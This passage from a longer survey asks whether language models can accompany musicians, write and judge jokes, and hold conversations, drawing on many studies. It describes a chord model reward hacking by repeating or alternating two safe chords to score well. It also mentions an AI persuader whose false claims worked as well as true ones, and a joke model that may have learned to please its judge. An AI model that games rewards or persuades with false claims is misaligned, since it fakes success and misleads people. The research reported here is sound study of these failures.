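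The musicians gave the system 4.3 out of 5 for enjoyment but, even at its best, only 2.7 for adapting to their melodies. Some complained that its playing barely reflected the structure of a song. One noticed no "inherent desire to resolve on bar 8", where players often expect a phrase to end.

### The same two chords

A model rewarded for choosing chords that fit the music can keep playing safe chords that suit many possible notes. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) reports that ReaLchords did this. A musician who played with it said the "harmony was fine but it was really dumb", because it kept giving him the same two chords. A penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row didn't solve the problem, perhaps because a model can avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords.

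This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Wu and colleagues added a second network, a discriminator, which learned to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. The model was then rewarded both for chords that the discriminator classified as real and for chords that fitted the melody. Endless repetition is easy to recognise as artificial, so it no longer scored well, and neither did realistic chords that ignored the melody. As the model improved, they kept training the discriminator, but only when the model was doing well against it, because otherwise the discriminator became too good for the model to learn from.

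Twelve experienced musicians then played with three models without knowing which was which. The new model had the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and sense of control. The new model was trained on three collections of songs and ReaLchords on only one, which could explain part of the difference. In simulations, however, a version of the new model that lacked only the discriminator's reward also played less varied chords.

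The prediction-only model had the opposite fault, with plenty of variety but poor harmony. It did best with a simulated partner that had learned to accommodate it. Its advantage disappeared with human partners, who didn't adapt to it in the same way. A duet can therefore sound good because one player does all the adapting, so a test of accompaniment needs some partners who don't always adapt.

### LiveBand

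In *LiveBand*, Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026) describe an accompaniment model that produces sound instead of chord symbols. They argue that predicting each step is the wrong training for an accompanist because it penalises any departure from the recorded part. A different bass line can suit the song equally well, and a good player who comes in slightly early can correct it on the next beat. LiveBand instead learns from a discriminator that receives about 12 seconds of the accompaniment together with the other instruments and classifies the whole passage as real or generated.

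At each step, the generator receives the other instruments' sound so far and some random numbers, and produces the sound to be played about a tenth of a second later. It never receives its own earlier output, though its internal activity carries information forward. It therefore works the same way during training and performance, which avoids the mismatch caused by teacher forcing.

Pasini and colleagues compared it with StreamMusicGen, which had learned by next-token prediction. Nineteen people completed the listening test.

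| Accompaniment | Beat alignment (0 to 1) | Fit with the other instruments (1 to 5) | Sound quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamMusicGen | 0.30 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| LiveBand | 0.64 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| The original part | 0.60 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Listeners gave StreamMusicGen 2.2 for fit, the same score they gave parts taken from the wrong song. Its beat alignment fell to 0.25 over the next ten seconds, while LiveBand's rose to 0.67. Playing close to the beat scores higher on this measure, even when a good player might deliberately play ahead of or behind it, so LiveBand's small lead over the original part doesn't mean it keeps better time than musicians.

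A version of LiveBand that received the whole recording, including the future, also scored 0.64 for beat alignment. When LiveBand had to play one second ahead of the latest sound it received, it still scored 0.60. Not knowing the future is therefore less of an obstacle than StreamMusicGen's results suggested. The two systems compress sound differently, which may explain some of the gap in sound quality but is less likely to explain why only LiveBand follows the beat.

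Accompanying a partner requires listening to her, so perception is part of this skill. StreamMusicGen and the prediction-only chord model received their partner's music but made poor use of it. Training them on their own recorded mistakes might have helped, and ReaLchords and LiveBand show two other ways to get a model to follow its partner.

The need for agency is less clear. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an agent as autonomous, sociable, reactive and able to take the initiative. ReaLchords and LiveBand react, and can follow a singer who changes key. ReaLchords also learned from rewards for how its chords turned out. But both trained with recorded parts that stayed the same whatever the model played, so neither could learn how its playing affects a partner or how to lead a singer into a new key.

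## Can such models make and understand jokes?

A comic on stage has to respond to other people, but a written joke can make strangers laugh later, and language models learn from written jokes. In several tests, people have rated models' jokes about as funny as human ones. The models are much worse at picking out which jokes people will find funny, and they often repeat the same few old jokes.

### Surprise and probability

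A language model learns to give high probabilities to what comes next, but a punchline has to surprise people. In *Who's Laughing Now?*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) argue that this training works against the incongruity that humour needs. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) call the conflict inherent.

The conflict is only apparent, because a model's predictions depend on the kind of text it is continuing. Take the pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon." In ordinary prose, a verb should follow "to", so "dragon" might have a probability of one in a million. If the writer is making a pun, it might have a probability of one in five, since dragons belong in fairy tales and the word sounds like "drag on". If $q$ is the probability, given the text so far, that a pun is coming, a good predictor gives the word a probability of

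$$p(\text{dragon})=q\times\frac{1}{5}+(1-q)\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

| Where the sentence appears | Chance that a pun is coming | Probability of "dragon" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious essay | 0 | 0.000001 | 19.9 |
| An essay by someone who occasionally jokes | 0.01 | 0.002 | 9.0 |
| A list of puns | 0.95 | 0.19 | 2.4 |

These figures are invented, but they show why learning how punchlines work lowers a model's loss. Someone reading the list also expects a pun, but usually hasn't worked out which one before it arrives. A joke has to surprise its reader, and it can still do so when the model has predicted the punchline.

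Even simple word counts can help rank jokes by how funny they are. *Duluth at SemEval-2017 Task 6* (2017) describes a program that ranked tweets by funniness using counts of short word sequences in funny tweets and in news. The program placed highly in a competition.

A pun needs more than an improbable ending. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick" is just as surprising and isn't a pun. Loakman and colleagues describe a method by He and colleagues (2019) that uses this difference. It takes a sentence containing "died", changes the word to "dyed", and adds a related word near the start, which might give "The hairdresser was ninety when she dyed." The neighbouring words lead the reader to expect "died", but "hairdresser" makes "dyed" fit.

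Ajayi and Mitra's own results also count against an inherent conflict. They trained their HumorGen model by ordinary next-token prediction on 12,000 jokes that another model had ranked highly. HumorGen did better than several much larger models, though only according to model judges. Further training on preferences between jokes didn't improve it.

### Choosing the ending first

Whoever wrote the dragon pun probably thought of "dragon" first and then looked for a subject that would lead up to it. A model that writes from left to right has to produce "fairy tales" before "dragon". Unless its internal activity already represents the ending when it writes "fairy tales", it can only reach a good ending by luck.

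Rhyming verse poses a similar problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team, at Anthropic, found that the model represented candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it wrote the line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the activity that represented "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit", according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). When they suppressed the activity for the rhyming sound instead, it ended with "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

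Claude 3.5 Haiku has had post-training, but training on prediction alone also rewards looking ahead. A comment on the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives the example of a question about what to call someone who studies the stars. To predict that the answer begins with "An" and not "A", a model has to anticipate "astronomer".

*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents a later word early on, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Claude seems to have done both, since the words before the rhyme changed too.

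The evidence from other models is mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that probes can detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and that this position carries more information about the rhyme in larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds forward but not backward planning in the Qwen-3 models. Interventions could make the larger models end a line on a new rhyme, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. *What's the plan?* reports both kinds of planning across 23 open models.

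A joke depends heavily on backward planning, because the set-up exists to make the punchline work. It may also be harder to plan than a couplet, whose first line supplies the sound to rhyme with. So the rhyme experiments make it plausible that a model can silently choose a punchline in advance, but they don't show that it does.

A model can also plan in writing. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, had models list associations with a topic, expand and refine the list, and then combine the associations into jokes. Writing from left to right is then much less of an obstacle, because the model has already written down ideas for the punchline when it starts the set-up.

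### Broken puns

Loakman and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying of a language model that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". But a model's training data may include an explanation of the same joke, or of a very similar one. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) therefore spoiled each of 200 puns in four ways.

| Change | Ending of "Long fairy tales have a tendency to…" |
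|---|---|
| None | dragon |
| A word with a similar meaning to "dragon" | wyvern |
| A word with a similar meaning to "drag on" | prolong |
| A nonsensical phrase with a similar sound | brag gone |
| A random word | tick |

Seven models had to say whether each sentence contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33 per cent of the endings with a similar sound. Its best result on any of the four changes was 59 per cent, for words like "prolong". On ordinary sentences without puns, the models were right about 80 per cent of the time or more, so they had no general tendency to report puns.

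The models also relied on familiar patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." In a standard test set, 171 of the 173 sentences with patterns like this were puns, so a model could do well by recognising the pattern. Zangari and Marcuzzo made a new set in which half the sentences with these patterns weren't puns, including "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." When GPT-4o labelled a sentence a pun, it was correct 98 per cent of the time on the standard set, but only 80 per cent of the time on the new one.

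Five native English speakers then examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66, the model proposed a meaning that the sentence didn't support, and in 50 it matched words that don't sound or look enough alike. Text doesn't contain the sounds of "dragon" and "drag on", so a model trained on it has to infer the resemblance from spelling and from what people write about sounds. Loakman and colleagues report that models are worse at writing puns on two similar-sounding words than on two meanings of one word, which fits this explanation.

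The spoiled puns may exaggerate the failure, however. A person who reads that fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern might recognise the original pun and answer that the sentence contains a badly told pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may likewise be repairing the puns. To do that, a model must know the original pun or something about how it works. It would be better to ask the models which ending works and what is wrong with the others, as Turing's examiner did with "a winter's day". The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

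Some evidence suggests that models learn more than individual jokes. *Jokes Aside* (2026) argues that a model's ability to tailor jokes to a request "strongly suggests" that it has learned some mechanisms of humour. The argument is weaker if the training data contain similar jokes. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) tested whether models could recognise a kind of humour they hadn't been trained on. Training on two other kinds instead of one improved accuracy by about two percentage points, and adding a third brought no further gain. So different kinds of humour seem to share something learnable, but perhaps not very much.

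### Predicting what people find funny

Someone can understand a joke without finding it funny, so researchers also test whether models can predict people's preferences. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) tested models on the New Yorker's caption contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon. Models did much worse than people at matching captions to cartoons and picking the funnier caption. A later comparison with 250 million caption ratings showed that models' rankings still differed systematically from people's. Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that models could reach expert level at ranking captions after a small amount of training on human preferences.

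*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. The models were given 4,947 rounds that people had already played online, and saw each round twice with the cards in a different order. They matched the human player's choice 13 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5.2 was among the weakest.

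These scores are better than they look, because each round records only one person's choice. If the most popular card in a typical round would get 20 per cent of players' votes, a judge who knew nothing about the player could expect to be right at most 20 per cent of the time. Fettach and colleagues had no data on how often people agree. But always choosing the card that had won most often in other rounds, without reading the sentence, was right 19 per cent of the time. The models didn't have those records, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

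The models agreed with one another in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, far more than they agreed with people. Some of this agreement came from shared preferences about topics. All five models chose cards about bodily functions more often than players did, and cards about politics less often. Card position also affected choices, with DeepSeek-V3.2 favouring the third card and Grok 4 the last. A simple formula using only each card's topic and position predicted Grok 4's choice 36 per cent of the time.

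Models and people may also value different qualities in jokes. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared how the two rated answers in Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny replies to a prompt. Their funniness ratings had a correlation of 0.17 to 0.27. Funniness was most closely related to empathy in people's ratings and to novelty in the models'. The models also overrated answers that had nothing to do with the prompt.

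### How funny are their jokes?

Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, found that people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes by ordinary people, and its satirical headlines about as funny as those of The Onion. Tikhonov and Ivanov report that the model's jokes were also comparable to human ones in an earlier blind test that used their method of brainstorming first. They point out that such comparisons can be unfair to the model, since human jokes are often collected because audiences liked them, while researchers may use whatever the model produces.

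Their own system did select among candidates, producing 50 for each task and using a model of human preferences to choose the best. It came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish in a 2026 competition in which people compared pairs of jokes. No humans competed, so the result shows that selection can make an entry competitive, but not how it would do against a professional comic.

Many rankings replace human judges with models. In *HumorRank* (2026), Ajayi and Mitra had Llama 3.3 70B judge 25,200 comparisons between jokes by nine models and no human writers. GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, produced a very similar ranking, but this agreement is weak support for the results because the card game suggests that models share tastes that people don't.

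To check the judges, three people compared 90 pairs of jokes. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the Llama judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This gives some support for using the Llama judge, but 90 pairs is a small sample and the people often disagreed. HumorGen's third and fourth places should be treated with particular caution because it learned from jokes that the same Llama judge had ranked highly, so it may have learned to produce what that judge ranks highly.

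A judge's instructions matter too. The HumorRank judges had to analyse each joke's mechanism and delivery before choosing. When Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked a model which of two jokes was better, its answers matched people's preferences only 32 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the collection of jokes. Guessing should give 50 per cent, so either the model often chose the joke people liked less or some of its answers didn't count as a choice.

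An AI can also joke about being a machine. In *Not Human, Funnier* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 32 people watched two online stand-up routines by AI performers, in random order. One performer was given a generic request for a talk show with jokes. The other joked about its life as a machine, claiming for example to have read every dad joke ever written and to be "basically fluent in disappointment". The machine-themed routine received an average humour rating of 4.9, compared with 3.7 for the generic one, a statistically significant difference.

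Some audience members found the machine's point of view fresh and the generic jokes about grocery shopping stale. But the machine comic's instructions also included comedy techniques that Huang and colleagues took from interviews with comedians and videos of their performances. The improvement may therefore come as much from those techniques as from the machine persona. Both performers were AI, so the study doesn't show whether people find the same joke funnier when they know a machine wrote it.

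### The same 25 jokes

In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that more than 90 per cent were repeats of the same 25. *Persona Generators* (2026) reports that ordinary prompts still produce clusters of jokes about atoms, skeletons and a snail that walks into a car dealership.

Some of the repetition may come from learning to predict text in which people repeat jokes. A base model should tell the joke about atoms ("they make up everything") roughly as often as it occurs in similar places in the training data. A model that starts each conversation afresh also has no record of the jokes it told in earlier ones, and a comedian who forgot every show might repeat a favourite joke too.

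Post-training can make this much worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that people who compare responses tend to favour those that a base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on their choices then makes typical answers more typical. Suppose a base model tells the atoms joke 10 per cent of the time and 90 other jokes 1 per cent of the time each. If preference training has the same effect as halving the temperature, it squares these probabilities and rescales them, and the atoms joke rises to

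$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+90\times0.01^2}\approx 53\%$$

This fits West and Potts (2025), cited in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), who found that base models are better than post-trained ones at randomness and creativity.

Post-training can also cause repetition when it doesn't use human preferences. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows ten jokes from a model fine-tuned on examples with the usual prediction loss. Four are about a chicken going to a séance and three are about atoms. Training with a different loss gave more varied jokes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that fine-tuning on examples can make a model either less or more varied, depending on the model and the data. So preference training is more likely to be the main cause of repetition, but the choice of examples and loss also matters.

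The variety may still be recoverable. Tikhonov and Ivanov got their 50 candidates by combining several post-trained models and prompting them for less probable answers.

### Amusement and a shared life

The brain-damaged patients who joke compulsively are evidence against the claim that a comic has to find things funny. The models' jokes are also evidence against it, although no one has shown that the models feel no amusement. As with EMI and Chopin's mazurkas, the people who wrote the original jokes may have needed amusement even if a model that learns from those jokes doesn't. People might also say that a comic has to have lived among the people who laugh.

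But a comic's own amusement also helps in deciding which jokes to keep, and models do this badly. Tikhonov and Ivanov think that choosing the best joke is now often harder for models than producing good candidates. They trained a simple program on people's choices, using 17 features such as a clear punchline, and it correctly predicted 64 to 83 per cent of new choices from the same source. Records of other people's reactions can therefore partly replace one's own.

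They can't replace knowledge of the particular audience. The program trained on Reddit votes was right 83 per cent of the time on Reddit, but only 51 or 52 per cent on the other two collections, which is about chance. The program trained on paid raters' judgements did better on the collections it hadn't been trained on, at 72 and 66 per cent, so some preferences are widely shared.

A comic learns about an audience partly by living among similar people, but a model can learn some of the same things from what those people write. Huang and colleagues' audience liked the machine's jokes that connected with their own lives, such as those about Mark Zuckerberg and virtual meetings, but were less amused when it complained about being overworked. The machine needed information about the audience's lives to make the jokes they liked, but no experience of living that way. This counts against the claim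 that making people laugh requires a shared life, but not against the view that sharing a joke with a friend involves a shared history as well as laughter.

A comic on stage also learns about that particular audience from its laughter. Huang and colleagues gave their audience buttons for applause and laughter. Quick, positive responses made the performer tell more jokes of the same kind, and slow or sparse ones made it change its material and pace. Both routines used the buttons, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback helped.

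## Can such models hold a conversation?

A conversation partner can do more than an audience can, such as ask what you meant, change the subject or talk over you. A model might sound like a person but lose track of what its partner has told it, or keep track of everything but reply too late. In text, language models can now pass for human for at least 15 minutes, and they change people's minds more effectively than expert persuaders do. They are worse at detecting when they have misunderstood someone and at choosing when to speak.

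### Sounding human

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's game with a five-minute limit. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, and both tried to be picked as the human. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from the research site Prolific, who took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned over 1,023 games.

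Jones and Bergen gave each language model one of two prompts. In the short prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included recent news and facts that the human players would know. The persona prompt also included instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

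| Machine | Prompt | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Short | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% |

If the interrogators had been guessing at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games too. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

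Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast and not his criterion for passing. GPT-4.5 and Llama reached that level even with the short prompt, as interrogators chose correctly 64 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent against Llama. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, under which interrogators must do no better than chance.

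The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, perhaps because slang and short replies are simple tricks that make a model seem human. Or post-training may have taught the models to write like helpful assistants, and the prompt may have got them to write as a character they could already play. Karvonen's chess network likewise played better when he raised its estimate of the players' skill. Running the test with a base model would help decide between these explanations.

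A machine that nobody could tell from a person should win half the time, but this model won 73 per cent of the time. An interrogator who reversed all her verdicts on it would have been right that often, so its messages must have differed from people's. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did. In an earlier test with one witness at a time, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators recognised actual humans as human only 67 per cent of the time and took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time.

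Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a score above half indicates a badly run experiment. They object that Jones and Bergen's players switched between roles and earned nothing for a correct verdict. In their version, the tester and the human witness both earn a bonus if the tester is right, so they work together to expose the machine. A model that passed a simple two-minute test failed this version. They also cite an experiment without a time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time.

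More time alone doesn't seem to be enough to expose newer models. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and their games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected GPT-5.2 to fail because they ran the test in Finnish, which is much scarcer than English in training data and differs a good deal between writing and everyday speech. They also had the model write its own role prompt so that its success wouldn't depend on a researcher's prompting skill.

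Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be from about 35 to 70 per cent. The judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, typically because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did better with questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models. The format also helped the model. Judges asked one question at a time and received both answers together, and the model was told to match the length of the human's answer.

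Most interrogators in the American games made small talk. Asking about the weather or human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, and Jones and Bergen note that training data contain many descriptions of how love or the wind on one's face feels. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions. A model may still be detectable when the questions concern a narrower kind of experience. In a test among rock climbers described by Segersven and Henttonen, a model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

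A model's conversation may still differ from a human's even when people can't tell the two apart. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models received pairs of dialogues and had to pick the one in which both speakers were human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time.

A five-minute test leaves out much of what makes conversation difficult. The median conversation in the original games had eight messages, about four from each side. The players were strangers with no history to remember and no shared task, so a misunderstanding had no consequences. The test didn't measure timing either, because the software delayed each machine's messages to make them look typed.

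### Keeping track of what both sides know

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, pairs of students settled on descriptions such as "the ice skater" by checking that they had understood each other. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measures how often models check understanding this way. The researchers took recorded conversations, including language lessons and chats with people who wanted emotional support, and had a model write the next turn at each point. They counted follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", and requests for clarification.

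GPT-3.5 produced fewer follow-up questions, acknowledgements and requests for clarification than people did. In the language lessons, it asked for clarification about 85 per cent less often. It also rarely did these things at the same points as people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, its agreement with people averaged about 11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and close to 0 for clarification. GPT-4 also fell well short of people in the emotional-support chats.

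We wouldn't expect this from prediction training alone, because people in the records ask these questions and an accurate predictor should ask them about as often. *Grounding Gaps* reports that training on people's preferences between responses made a model do less of this checking. This may be because people who compare single replies prefer a full answer over a clarifying question. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a later study of real chat logs by Shaikh and colleagues, found that models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request.

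A model that doesn't check what the user wants has to guess, and a wrong guess can harm its later answers. For example, someone might ask for a program that adds up a shop's sales, and mention only later that she wants monthly totals and that refunds count as negative. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with the requirements either given in one message or spread over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the requirements were spread out.

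The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but the main change was a much larger gap between their best and worst attempts, so they could often do the task but not reliably. They tended to fill in missing details early, offer a complete solution too soon and then keep relying on it. Sinha and colleagues' models had a similar problem with running totals, where earlier mistakes led to more mistakes.

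*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users in this experiment were unusually passive. They never corrected a model's wrong assumption, whereas the shop owner would presumably say, "No, by month." The paper adds a mediator that rewrites the user's messages to state what she wants before passing them to the model. This recovered much of the lost performance in several models, and the paper concludes that the main problem is a mismatch between what users say and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability.

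The mediator does show that the models can do more than their scores suggested. But a large part of being good at conversation is working out what someone means by an incomplete remark, and asking when you can't. A model that needs a mediator to do this is still poor at conversation, even though it is good at the task.

### Working out what someone believes

Keeping track of shared knowledge also means tracking what the other person doesn't know. Psychologists test this in children with false-belief stories. In one, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who points to the box hasn't separated what Sally believes from what is true.

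Kosinski (2024) wrote 40 new tasks of this kind for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each included a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task, so one that always answered as if the character were mistaken would fail. The earliest models passed none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 passed 20 per cent, and the GPT-4 of June 2023 passed 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-old children.

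*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to a story could make such abilities fail. In one standard story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would think it contained chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave the same answer. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label. The model seems to have learned how these stories usually go without learning how people form beliefs from what they see.

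Ullman argued that failures on altered stories should count for more than successes on familiar ones, which is right if the question is whether the model understands beliefs. But his results are for one old model, and Kosinski's stories with true beliefs guard against the same shortcut. A model can also fail for reasons other than misunderstanding beliefs. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 matched or beat them on false beliefs and hints but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. GPT-4 usually didn't give a definite answer about whether the speaker had known. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly, so it had apparently made the inference but was too cautious to state it.

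As with Othello, interventions provide better evidence than scores. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found that probes could detect from a model's internal activity whether a character's belief was true, separately from the facts of the situation. Altering that activity changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs.

Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in more detail. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and one may or may not be able to see what the other is doing. They copied the model's activity from one story into another and found that Llama 3 stores a link between each character, container and drink, and looks it up when asked what the character believes. If the model reads that one character can see the other, it uses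 this to add to what the first character knows.

So these models do more than repeat the endings of familiar stories. But the stories state who sees what, whereas someone in conversation has to infer it. The models had also undergone post-training, and none of these experiments shows whether prediction alone would have produced the same mechanism.

### Knowing when to speak

In spoken conversation, people reply almost at once, even though nothing marks the end of a turn as clearly as pressing a key does in a text chat. Many voice assistants wait for a silence, turn the speech into text, have a language model write a reply, and read it aloud. This is slow, and a silence may only mean that the user is thinking.

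Models that listen and speak at once don't have to wait for the other speaker to finish. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on 2,000 hours of telephone calls, without text. Each speaker was on a separate channel, and the model learned to predict the next units of sound on both channels together. It generated dialogues with laughter and overlapping speech, and its turn-taking was more natural than that of a system that first converted speech to text, but its words made little sense. Prediction can therefore teach a model the rhythm of conversation even if it understands very little of what is said, at least when the model produces both sides.

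Moshi (Défossez et al., 2024) has to respond to a real person. It divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and keeps one stream for the user's voice and another for its own. At every frame, it takes in the user's latest sound and predicts its own next sound, which is silence while it listens. It also predicts the text of its own words slightly ahead of the sound, which improves what it says. Its delay is about 200 milliseconds, close to the average gap between human speakers.

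A model that replies quickly can still reply at the wrong moment. Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Turns*, had people talk to such systems and found that the systems sometimes failed to speak up when they should, interrupted too aggressively and rarely made sounds, such as "mm-hm", that show someone is listening. *Full-Duplex-Bench*, by Lin and colleagues (2025), includes recordings in which a speaker pauses in the middle of a turn, and Moshi often started talking during the pause.

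The cause may be the same as for accompaniment models trained only on finished songs, since recorded calls probably contain few badly timed interruptions like the model's own.

Spoken systems are also easier to recognise than written ones. In a spoken Turing test reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84 per cent of the dialogues between a person and a machine. They may have recognised the machines by their voices as much as by their timing. Models were worse judges, averaging 45 per cent accuracy over all the dialogues, compared with 73 per cent for people.

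### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is one purpose of conversation that researchers can measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

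| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

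The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, give or take 1.7), and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims seemed to be about as persuasive as true ones.

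The AI therefore didn't win by understanding its partner especially well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the person, although one study found that tailored messages worked better. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening also did no better than those who relied on facts. But volume isn't the AI's only strength, because the slowed-down AI still equalled some of the world's best debaters with about the same number of words.

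It also isn't clear that the AI pursued an aim of its own. The researchers gave it a position to argue for and told it to persuade by providing information, which earlier research had found to be the most effective strategy. It still had to keep to that position for several turns and answer objections, which requires more than producing a fluent reply.

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. People who had talked to it gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group did, while those who had talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The fundraisers were typing to strangers, which may not be how they work best. Five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

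### Can there be a conversation without intentions?

Herbert Clark argued in *Using Language* (1996) that a conversation is a joint action, like a duet. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) that to do something together in the full sense, participants must respond to each other's intentions and actions, be committed to the shared activity, and be prepared to help each other do their parts. If conversation has to meet these conditions, a system without intentions can't take part in one, however good its replies are. This is a claim about what counts as conversation, so a high score in a Turing test can't refute it.

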